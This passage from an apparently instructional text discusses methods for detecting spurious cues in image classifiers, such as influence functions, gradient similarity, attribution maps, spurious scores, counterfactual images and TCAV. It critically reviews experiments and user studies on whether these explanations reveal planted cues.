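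Part of the problem is that the formula assumes a single best set of weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that large networks have many equally good sets and that training usually stops before reaching any of them. $H$ may then have negative eigenvalues or no inverse, and without an inverse the formula is undefined. In practice, researchers replace $H$ with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and add a damping term $\lambda$ so that an inverse exists.

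*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the modified formula answers a different question from retraining. To a first approximation, it describes how the weights would move from their present values $\theta_0$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

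Here $D$ measures how far the network's outputs on the training images have moved. With a negative $\epsilon$, the network has to fit $z$ less well while keeping its other outputs and its weights nearly unchanged. An influence score is therefore evidence about the current network, but a poor predictor of the effect of retraining. For this reason, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates for groups of images against this objective rather than the reweighted training objective.

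Groups of training images matter in a search for spurious cues because a classifier usually learns the same cue from many images. If 500 training images have a hospital tag, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Measuring what the tag contributed would require removing or editing all 500.

### Gradient cosine similarity

Gradient cosine similarity leaves out $H$ and compares only the directions of the two gradients:

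$$s(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\big).$$

A small training step on $z$ moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on $z$. If the test image's loss gradient points in the same direction as that of $z$, the step also lowers the loss on the test image, and $s$ is positive. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the step raises the loss on the test image, and $s$ is negative. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) proves a related result, that in most standard networks with a single output, two images with the same output gradient also get the same output.

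The method needs one gradient per training image, and computing them all takes about as long as one pass of training. Storing the gradients of 50,000 images for ResNet-18 would require about 2.2 terabytes, so recomputing them for each test image may be more practical.

Bacha and George preferred gradient cosine similarity because it returned images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often returned outliers. They also show that $H^{-1}$ becomes nearly a constant with very strong damping. Dividing each influence by the size of the weight change that the training image causes then gives almost the same ranking as the cosine.

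But a list of similar-looking images is not necessarily more accurate. Koh and Liang point out that training images with a high loss have more influence, so an outlier may belong on the list. They also left out $H^{-1}$ when calculating influence for a linear classifier that separates sevens from ones. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image of a seven then counted as helpful for recognising a seven, and every image of a one counted as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images were sevens.

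The cosine would have the same signs in that classifier, so the most similar training image would always have the same label as the test image. This may partly explain why gradient cosine similarity did so well when Hanawa and colleagues tested whether the most similar training image belongs to the predicted class.

### Finding the region that mattered

A list of influential training images doesn't show what the network learned from them. If most of them show sheep on grass, the network may have learned either the sheep or the grass. Training feature attribution, which Bacha and George introduced for image classifiers, marks the part of a training image that mattered for a particular test prediction. It applies feature attribution to the similarity score $s$ instead of to a class score:

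$$\text{map} = \nabla_{x}\, s\big((x,y),\,z_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the training image and $y$ its label. The same training image can have different maps for different test images. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

Bacha and George explain the idea with ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights. The true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$. All the training points but one have $x_2=0$, so only the last point, $(0,c)$ with label $c$, provides information about the second feature. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the prediction for a test point $(0,t)$ is

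$$\frac{tc^2}{c^2+\lambda}.$$

If $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=1$, the prediction is 4/5, or 0.8. (The true value is 1, but the penalty shrinks it.) In ridge regression, one can divide a prediction exactly among the training points and their features:

| Training point | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any point with $x_2=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,2)$, with label 2 | 0 | $2\times2\times\tfrac15=0.8$ | 0.8 |

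The prediction comes entirely from the second feature of the only informative point. Retraining without that point gives a prediction of 0, which confirms the result.

An influence function would identify the same point but greatly underestimate its effect, estimating that removing the point would lower the prediction by only 0.16. The estimate is too small because it uses the second derivative of the total loss with respect to the second weight with the point included, which is 5. Removing the point reduces this derivative to 1.

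Bacha and George calculate the map differently for neural networks, and for this point their map would be blank. The training and test gradients point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is already at its maximum of 1, and a tiny change to the training point does not affect it. Averaging over noisy copies, as they do with SmoothGrad, would give the second feature a small positive value. Blank maps should be uncommon in deep networks, where similarities rarely reach 1, but the exact result for ridge regression does not show that the maps for deep networks are accurate.

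### A check with masked training images

Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on 90% of the training images and held out the other 10%. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 held-out images most similar to it by gradient cosine. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels in each, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the masked image for one step. As a control, they did the same but kept an equal number of random pixels.

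| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-ranked pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-ranked pixels lowered the test loss more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60% of pixels. But the 1,000 pairs include only 50 different test images, so the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

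The experiment also doesn't show what the network learned during training, because the masked images came from the reserve and the network trained on each for only one step. The similarity score is designed to predict the effect of one small step, so the maps should do well on this test. A stronger test would be to mask the highlighted region in all the relevant training images and retrain the network from scratch.

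Koh and Liang had used a similar derivative to attack a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. For each of 591 test images separately, they changed one of the 1,800 training images so slightly that people could not see the difference. This changed the prediction for 335 of the test images. A network can therefore be very sensitive to training pixels that mean nothing to a person, which may be one reason the maps need smoothing.

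### The sheep and the red square

Bacha and George also planted a cue. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows.

For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the animal, and the test image had no red square to highlight. The most influential training images by gradient cosine similarity were sheep with the square, and the training feature attribution map highlighted the square. An investigator who did not know about the cue could have discovered it this way.

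The published evidence for this comparison is a single test image. In a larger experiment with dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, Bacha and George added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. As that percentage rose, so did the share of the highest-ranked training pixels that fell inside the square. But they made these maps for test images of ships to which they had also added the square, so the experiment does not show how often the method finds a cue that is missing from the test image.

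Adebayo and colleagues recommend ranking training images with a test image that contains the suspected cue. This is a sensible precaution once an investigator has a cue in mind, but it doesn't help find an unknown one.

### The spurious score

Adding the cue to images of other classes measures directly whether the cue can change a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score for a cue $c$ and a class $j$. They take images that do not contain the cue and that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the cue, and count the share that the model now assigns to class $j$:

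$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x+c)=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $x+c$ is the image with the cue added. The condition $\hat y(x)\neq j$ is essential. Among images already assigned to class $j$, a model that ignored the cue would keep nearly all of them there and get a score close to 1.

Suppose a model labels 200 X-rays "healthy", then labels 170 of them "pneumonia" after someone adds a hospital tag. The spurious score is 170/200, or 0.85. In their trials, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested. These cut-offs separate clear cases, but many real models may fall between them. A low score is also weak evidence if it comes from only a few images. If none of 20 images changes class, the true score could still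 be as high as 0.14.

The score measures whether the cue is enough to produce the label, which is different from whether the model needs it. The two models from the discussion of attribution maps, in which an object and a tag interact, show the difference:

| Model | Tag added to images with neither | Tag removed from images with both |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both object and tag | None move into the class | All leave the class |
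| Either is enough | All move into the class | None leave the class |

A model that needs both the object and the tag gets a spurious score of 0, although it fails on every object without a tag. An investigator should therefore also remove the cue from images of the class and count how many the model no longer assigns to that class. Recording the change in the class probability is also useful, because a cue can raise it from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the label.

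In Bacha and George's experiment with dogs and ships, adding the square to ships exposed the problem sooner than leaving it off dogs. As the share of training dogs with the square increased, the network soon began to label ships with the square "dog", but it continued to recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

### The white square on automobiles

For an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained one network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 300 of cats and 300 of automobiles. He trained another on the same images after adding a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the top left corner of every automobile image.

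| Accuracy | Clean test images | Marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Network trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield does not specify which test images had the square, and these figures can't be interpreted without knowing that. If he had marked the cats too, the network trained with the square would have labelled most of them "automobile", and its accuracy would have been close to 50%. The 98.0% therefore makes sense only if he marked the automobiles but not the cats.

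The cats are the same in both columns, so the 35-point difference in overall accuracy must come from the automobiles. If half the test images were cats, accuracy on automobiles differed by 70 points, with the network recognising 96% to 100% of those with the square but only 26% to 30% of those without it.

This is strong evidence that the network needs the square to recognise many automobiles, but it is not a spurious score. Measuring that would require adding the square to the cat images and counting how many the network labels "automobile". The marked test set resembles one drawn from the same faulty data as the training images. On the marked set, the network that relies on the square beats the ordinary network by 14.5 points.

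Birchfield's attribution maps differ from those in the sheep experiment. The Grad-CAM map of the network trained with the square still peaked in the top left corner on 92% of clean images, even without the square. The plain gradient peaked there on 56%. The ordinary network's maps never peaked in that corner, even on marked images. So a map can sometimes highlight where a missing cue would be, but Bacha and George's example shows that this is unreliable. A bright spot on an empty corner would also be easy to dismiss as noise.

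### Separating the cue from the edit

Adding or removing a cue also changes the image in other ways. A pasted square covers whatever was behind it and creates sharp edges that were not in the original photograph. The ordinary network in Birchfield's example never learned to use the white square, but its accuracy was three points lower on marked images. This difference may be due to chance, or the square may have hidden something useful.

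The simplest control is to paste a harmless patch of the same size in the same place as the suspected cue. If a white square in the corner moves 180 of 200 cat images into the class "automobile" and a grey square moves 10, their spurious scores are 0.90 and 0.05. The grey square's score suggests that covering the corner accounts for a small part of the white square's effect. If the grey square moved 150 images instead, the network would probably be responding to any square in that corner, or to the loss of what the square covers. Pasting the white square elsewhere would help show whether its position matters.

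A similar control works for removal. An investigator who erases a tag and fills the gap from the surrounding pixels should use the same software to erase and fill an equal area without a tag. Saving an image in a compressed format such as JPEG can change its pixels slightly, so the unedited images should be saved the same way. If available, a second network trained without the cue is a useful comparison, because any change in its predictions must come from the editing itself rather than the cue.

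Edits can also make a cue look less important than it is. A pasted tag that is brighter or larger than the real ones may not trigger the network's response. Before concluding that a network ignores a tag, an investigator should copy real tags from several training images and paste them where they normally appear.

### Counterfactual images

Software can easily blur a whole image or change its brightness. But some cues are part of the scene, such as arched eyebrows on a face or a lake behind a bird, and adding or removing them requires redrawing part of the image. A generative model can do this. The result is a counterfactual image, a synthetic version of a real image with changes that alter a classifier's prediction.

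Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, create such images with an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers $z_0$ and a decoder $D$ turns the list back into an image. To weaken the prediction of a classifier $f_b$, they change the list to

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

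and decode it. They increase $\lambda$ until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Changing the compressed list instead of the pixels keeps the result close to a plausible photograph, whereas an adversarial example might change the prediction with invisible noise. The whole procedure takes a few seconds per image.

They then give the new image to a second classifier $f_1$, which detects the suspected cue, and compute the relative change,

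$$\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b},$$

where $\Delta f$ is a classifier's output for the changed image $D(z_\lambda)$ minus its output for the unchanged reconstruction $D(z_0)$.

A value near 1 means that both outputs fell by about the same amount, so the change that weakened the original prediction also weakened the cue. A value near 0 means that the cue classifier's output hardly changed, and a negative value means that it rose.

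To test the method, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile detector by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow detector to that of an ordinary smile detector. In their example, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the ordinary detector and 0.97 with the biased one. This was an easy test because they used the same arched-eyebrow detector to plant the cue and to look for it.

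In a comparison of existing face classifiers, with 400 images per class, the relative change between two classifiers did not always match the correlation between their labels in the training data. It was low for "male" and "big nose", which were strongly correlated, and high for "pointy nose" and "smiling", which were only weakly correlated. Correlations in the data are therefore a poor guide to which cues a classifier uses. However, the classifiers shared all their layers except the last, which may have made some of them respond to the same changes.

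Cohen and colleagues also tested three models on Waterbirds. One was trained in the ordinary way. Another was trained with GroupDRO, which tries to reduce the error in the group where the model does worst. The third was trained with JTT, which trains a second time with more emphasis on images that the model got wrong. The AUC is computed from images chosen so that the background contradicts the label.

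| Training method | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The three models rank in the same order on both measures, which supports the method. But the size of the relative change is a poor measure of harm. GroupDRO greatly improved the AUC but reduced the relative change for water only from 0.35 to 0.25. In another experiment, on blond hair and sex in celebrity portraits, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.93 while the relative change moved only from −0.081 to −0.039.

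The formula compares the changed image with the decoder's reconstruction of the original, not the original itself, so flaws that the decoder adds to every image affect both outputs and mostly cancel out. This doesn't remove flaws that appear only when the list of numbers changes. The generator may also change several things at once, such as the lake and the shape of the bird, so a counterfactual image is weaker evidence about a single cue than a clean edit.

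The cue classifier can be wrong too. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches. Changing the beach alters both predictions, so someone might wrongly conclude that the cow classifier relies on chickens. They suggest using several classifiers for the same cue, each trained on different data.

A relative change near 0 may only mean that the generator could not alter the cue. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with Waterbirds, where their autoencoder, trained on a very broad collection of photographs, struggled to change individual features. Before accepting a low value, an investigator should check the generated images to confirm that the background changed.

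## Whether people find a cue they were not told about

An investigator can test a cue, for example by pasting a tag onto X-rays or redrawing a lake, only after suspecting it. To find out how often people suspect a cue, researchers plant one in the training images, show people the network's explanations, and ask whether they trust the network.

### Ten breeds on ten backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) groups classifier faults by where they arise. The training data may contain spurious cues or wrong labels, a programming error may reset some weights to random values, and users may give the finished network images of a kind it never trained on.

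For the spurious cue, they put every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then got 97% of test images right when they showed only sky or bamboo. The researchers made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with an ideal map that puts everything on the background. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures $a$ and $b$ one small window at a time:

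$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The average over all windows is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for two pictures of random noise.

Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but the researchers built that map partly from each method's own attribution for an empty background. The second score therefore measures consistency more than correctness, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest on it.

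Attribution maps did little to help find wrong labels, because the map of a mislabelled training image looked much the same (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99) whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one.

The researchers then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. In the training images for the faulty network, each of ten breeds had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The testers saw photographs with the same backgrounds, along with the predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

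| Average rating | Normal network | Network trained with the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attribution maps and rely mainly on the predictions. That fits the other faults, where the predictions were often visibly wrong. But it is hard to detect a background cue from the predictions when the test photographs have the usual backgrounds. Yet testers who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one, and most of them said that the map did not highlight what they expected. Testers who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one.

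All the testers saw maps, so the study can't show how many would have become suspicious just from seeing every Great Pyrenees in snow.

### When only the cue can predict the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected to treating a map that highlights only the background as ideal. They trained a network on the bird-and-dog data and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. If a network uses both, such a map is wrong because it leaves out the animal.

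They therefore designed datasets in which only the cue can predict the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, and kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise. Without a cue, no network's expected accuracy can exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r=0.5$. They then picked one of the two labels and altered every image that now had it, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on such data must be using the alteration.

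Of 100 networks trained with $r=0.5$, 70 scored above 95%. Nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region, but none of the five methods tested came consistently close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. On average, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution from SHAP as one outside. The result depended strongly on the type of alteration.

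The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can use the absence of a watermark to label an image, but LIME, for example, only greys out parts of an image, so it can hide a watermark but can't add one.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ to see whether attribution shifts to the birds when their species becomes informative. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, gives the cue at least $1.5-r$ of the total attribution, or 70% when $r=0.8$. SHAP's attribution fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other cues.

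They recommend a dry run, in which developers train a network that is certain to use a known cue and check whether their attribution method reveals it. If the method misses the cue, developers have good reason not to rely on a clean map from the real network.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the investigator doesn't know about. They used hand X-rays labelled with one of five bone-age stages, knee X-rays labelled with one of five arthritis grades, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they gave one class a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to identify the networks that relied on the cue (spurious models) and those that ignored all the cues (normal models).

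Their measures compare maps by SSIM. The ideal map here puts everything on the cue. The table gives the results for bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, image with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and ideal map, image with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal model, image with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
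| Spurious and normal model, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious model and ideal map, image with blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods missed the blur. They did much better with the tag, but only when the image contained it.

### False alarms

The maps of the normal model also resembled the ideal map, although that model ignored the tag. Depending on the method, the spurious model's score was 0.09 to 0.21 higher on bone age and 0.01 to 0.13 higher on knees. On dogs, the plain gradient gave the normal model a higher score (0.76) than the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

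One likely reason is that pasted text has sharp edges, and some attribution methods, especially guided backpropagation, tend to highlight edges. A normal model may also respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction, which the spurious score would not detect.

The similarity scores probably exaggerate the problem, though. The ideal map for a small tag is black almost everywhere. If a window is black in both maps, all the means and variances in the SSIM formula are zero, so the SSIM is 1. If 5% of the windows touch the tag, an all-black map would score about 0.95 against the ideal map, even though it gives the tag no attribution. Adebayo and colleagues judge their scores against pairs of random noise images, which is too lenient a standard for maps that are mostly dark. The share of attribution that falls on the tag, which Zhou and colleagues used, would be easier to interpret.

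There is other evidence that false alarms occur. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compared attribution maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs where the relative importance of the features was known. Some methods were more likely than others to give too much importance to a feature that mattered less.

When few classifiers rely on a cue, even a moderate rate of false alarms can mean that most of the classifiers people suspect are sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 classifiers rely on a cue, and that people who read the maps suspect 60% of those 100 and 30% of the other 900. They would suspect 330 classifiers, of which only 60 (18%) rely on a cue, and would miss the other 40 that do. Adding the suspected cue to new images can clear most of the 270 sound classifiers, but it doesn't detect the 40 that no one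 suspected.

### Would two normal models differ as much?

An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. For those images, the maps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets, excluding guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues call a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, so by their standard the maps differed considerably. They nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue.

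Both could be true, because two networks trained on the same data can also have different maps if they start from different random weights. If two normal models had a similarity of 0.37, an investigator could learn nothing from the difference between spurious and normal models. If their similarity were 0.80, the tag would have changed the maps even for images without it. The researchers trained five networks for each condition but don't report how similar the normal ones were to each other.

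In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues took this variation into account. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to identify whether a single explanation came from a spurious or a normal network, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks.

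The score is the accuracy of this second classifier, so 0.5 means it found no useful information. Differences among the normal networks can't raise the score, because the classifier has to separate all the normal networks from all the spurious ones. In theory, its lowest possible loss is $1-\text{JS}$ bits, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. JS is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were often too far from this limit to estimate it.

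Integrated Gradients and lists of influential training images did best. Among images without the planted cue, accuracy was highest for those from the class it had been planted in and lowest for those from other classes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the cue was noise. Explanations can therefore contain information about a cue that is missing from the image, at least for simple shapes. Birchfield's maps may show how, since they often peaked in the empty corner where the white square would have been.

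Cardozo and colleagues argue that people often can't see this information. But their classifier also had a large advantage over a person, because it learned from 140 networks with known labels, and the spurious ones all relied on the same cue as those in the test. An investigator usually has one network and no examples of the fault. The experiment shows that the information exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding unknown cues.

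### Asking about a named concept

The 2022 trial also included TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. TextCAVs, from the 2024 competition, is a version that starts from words. TCAV starts from images:

1. Collect images that show the concept and others that do not.
2. Record the features $h$ that the network computes for them in one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights $v_c$ give the direction of the concept.
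3. For each image of class $k$, compute $\nabla_h S_k(h)\cdot v_c$, the rate at which the class score changes as the features move in that direction.
4. Report the share of images for which this rate is positive.

If moving towards "tag" raises the pre-puberty score for 190 of 200 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.95. A high score can arise by chance. The class score is usually a linear function of a network's last layer of features, so moving in a given direction changes it at the same rate for every image. The TCAV score is then either 0 or 1, even for a random direction. Adebayo and colleagues therefore fitted the linear classifier 100 times and tested whether the results were statistically significant.

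TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. The researchers then tested parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so a user who did not think to test for a tag would have had no warning.

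A method called ACE is meant to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. In the researchers' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and failed for stripes and blur.

Influence functions, the trial's third kind of explanation, also required an image with the cue. With such an image, they returned more tagged training images for a spurious model than for a normal one. But spurious models also scored better on a common check of influence rankings, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image. This makes sense because all the tagged images belonged to one class. Someone judging networks by that check would have trusted the spurious model more.

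### Two hundred testers

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, on the same scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
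|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations helped people detect the cue when they had not been told about it, because no group of these people clearly rejected the spurious model. Among people who had been told, only those with TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

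This reading depends on treating a 3 as a failure. Without an explanation, uninformed people gave both models a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3, and their ratings of the spurious model differed significantly from the control group's in the researchers' tests. A 3 would be a useful partial warning in a company where it leads to further testing, but it would make no difference in one that ships any model that nobody clearly objects to.

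Influential training images did not give people even a partial warning. They also lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, but people rated the normal model 3 as well, so the images only made them more cautious in general.

TCAV's advantage among informed people is also less clear than it looks. Their median rating for the spurious model was one point below that for the normal model with both TCAV and SmoothGrad. The TCAV group gave both models lower ratings. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. In a group of 25, one person changing their rating can move the median from 4 to 3.

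The ratings don't show whether people who lowered their rating had noticed the planted cue or were uneasy about something else. A trial that asked people to name the cue would be more useful to an investigator, who has to know what to remove from the images.

### Maps or similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a larger study of a different task. They showed 320 online participants a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class. The study compared attribution with a simple kind of prototype, but it didn't involve a planted cue.

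| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (finds the pixels that best support the label) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| A heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar training images helped most. Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap that ignored the classifier, so people apparently gained little from what Grad-CAM showed about the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar training images both made people significantly less accurate. Only a third of the labels in the study were correct, so someone who called every label wrong would have scored about 67%, higher than any group on dog breeds.

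Heatmaps did better on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues left out the images they had altered to fool the network and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected labels by the network's confidence alone was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dog breeds, people did worse than the automatic rule whether or not they saw heatmaps.

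The difference between the two datasets probably comes from what people already know. Most people can recognise ImageNet's everyday objects, but few can tell similar breeds apart, so they can't judge whether a highlighted ear supports the label. Nguyen and colleagues also found that common automatic scores for heatmaps, such as whether the brightest point lies on the object, poorly predicted how well people did when using the heatmaps.

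### Captions instead of maps

Recent work has tried to replace the person who interprets the heatmap. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, which measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained a network to tell handwritten fives from eights, using only red fives and green eights. A heatmap does little to show which cue the network uses, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

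They compared the network's internal activation maps with CLIP's on the same images, then replaced activation maps in four of CLIP's layers with the most similar ones from the network. They gave the altered CLIP two captions about colour and two about shape, and measured how the matches changed. Colour dominated for the network trained on coloured digits, and shape dominated for one trained on grey digits.

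This avoids the problem of overlapping features, but the researchers had to write the captions. As with TCAV, a cue that nobody thinks to describe will not appear in the results. The transfer is also partial, since only 3,840 of the network's 22,720 activation maps fit into CLIP. Koller and colleagues tested the method on one obvious cue and did not run a study with people.

### Why the famous discoveries succeeded

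These mixed results are compatible with the well-known successes of attribution maps, such as revealing the snow behind the wolves and the copyright tag on the horse photographs. In both cases, the cue was easy to see, the inspected images contained it, and the inspectors knew that it had nothing to do with the animal. In the husky study, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow before they saw any explanation.

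Maps usually fail when the cue is hard to see, as with the blurred backgrounds. They also have nothing to highlight, except perhaps an empty corner, when the inspected images don't contain the cue. The Grad-CAM map of the misclassified sheep mostly highlighted the animal, because the red square was only in the training images.

Knowledge of the field matters because a map doesn't show whether a highlighted feature is legitimate. An engineer might mistake a chest drain highlighted on an X-ray for a sign of disease, while a radiologist would recognise it as treatment. Adebayo and colleagues raised a related doubt about their 2020 study, that people may rely less on predictions when they can't judge for themselves whether the breed is right.

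People can still miss a cue when all three conditions are met. The strips above and below the aeroplanes were visible, the inspected images contained them, and the inspectors were experts. But the strips were plain blue and looked like sky, and the inspectors noticed them only after software had grouped the maps.

The famous cases also give a biased picture of how well maps work, because researchers publish the cues they find and rarely count the maps that showed nothing or falsely suggested a cue. Trials with planted cues do count these maps, but *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios. A planted cue often appears in every image of a class, while only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so real cues may be harder to notice. But a real investigator can spend weeks on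 one classifier and edit images to test each suspicion, which the testers could not.

Investigators are more likely to find an unknown cue if they make attribution maps for training images as well as test images, because any cue the network learned from its training data must appear in some of the training images. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must explain the class that the cue accompanies, so the investigator should go through the classes one at a time.

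## Whether these checks can replace domain-specific performance metrics

Prototypes and attribution maps can't replace domain-specific performance metrics, which measure success as the field of use defines it, because they don't count errors. A medical screening programme, for example, might measure what share of ill patients a model finds if it may wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy ones. Still, a developer who goes through the attribution maps class by class may find a hospital tag that no test score revealed, and may then trust such checks more than the scores. The case for replacing the metrics is stronger than it first looks, and parts of it point to real weaknesses in how developers use them.

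### The case for replacement

An attribution map can be made from a single unlabelled image, but measuring performance requires labelled images from the place where people will use the model, and there may be very few. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia models on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for their best model's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which is too wide to tell a mediocre model from a good one. A hospital needs about 140 patients with pneumonia to measure a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points. At Indiana's rate of 1%, that means labelling nearly 14,000 X-rays.

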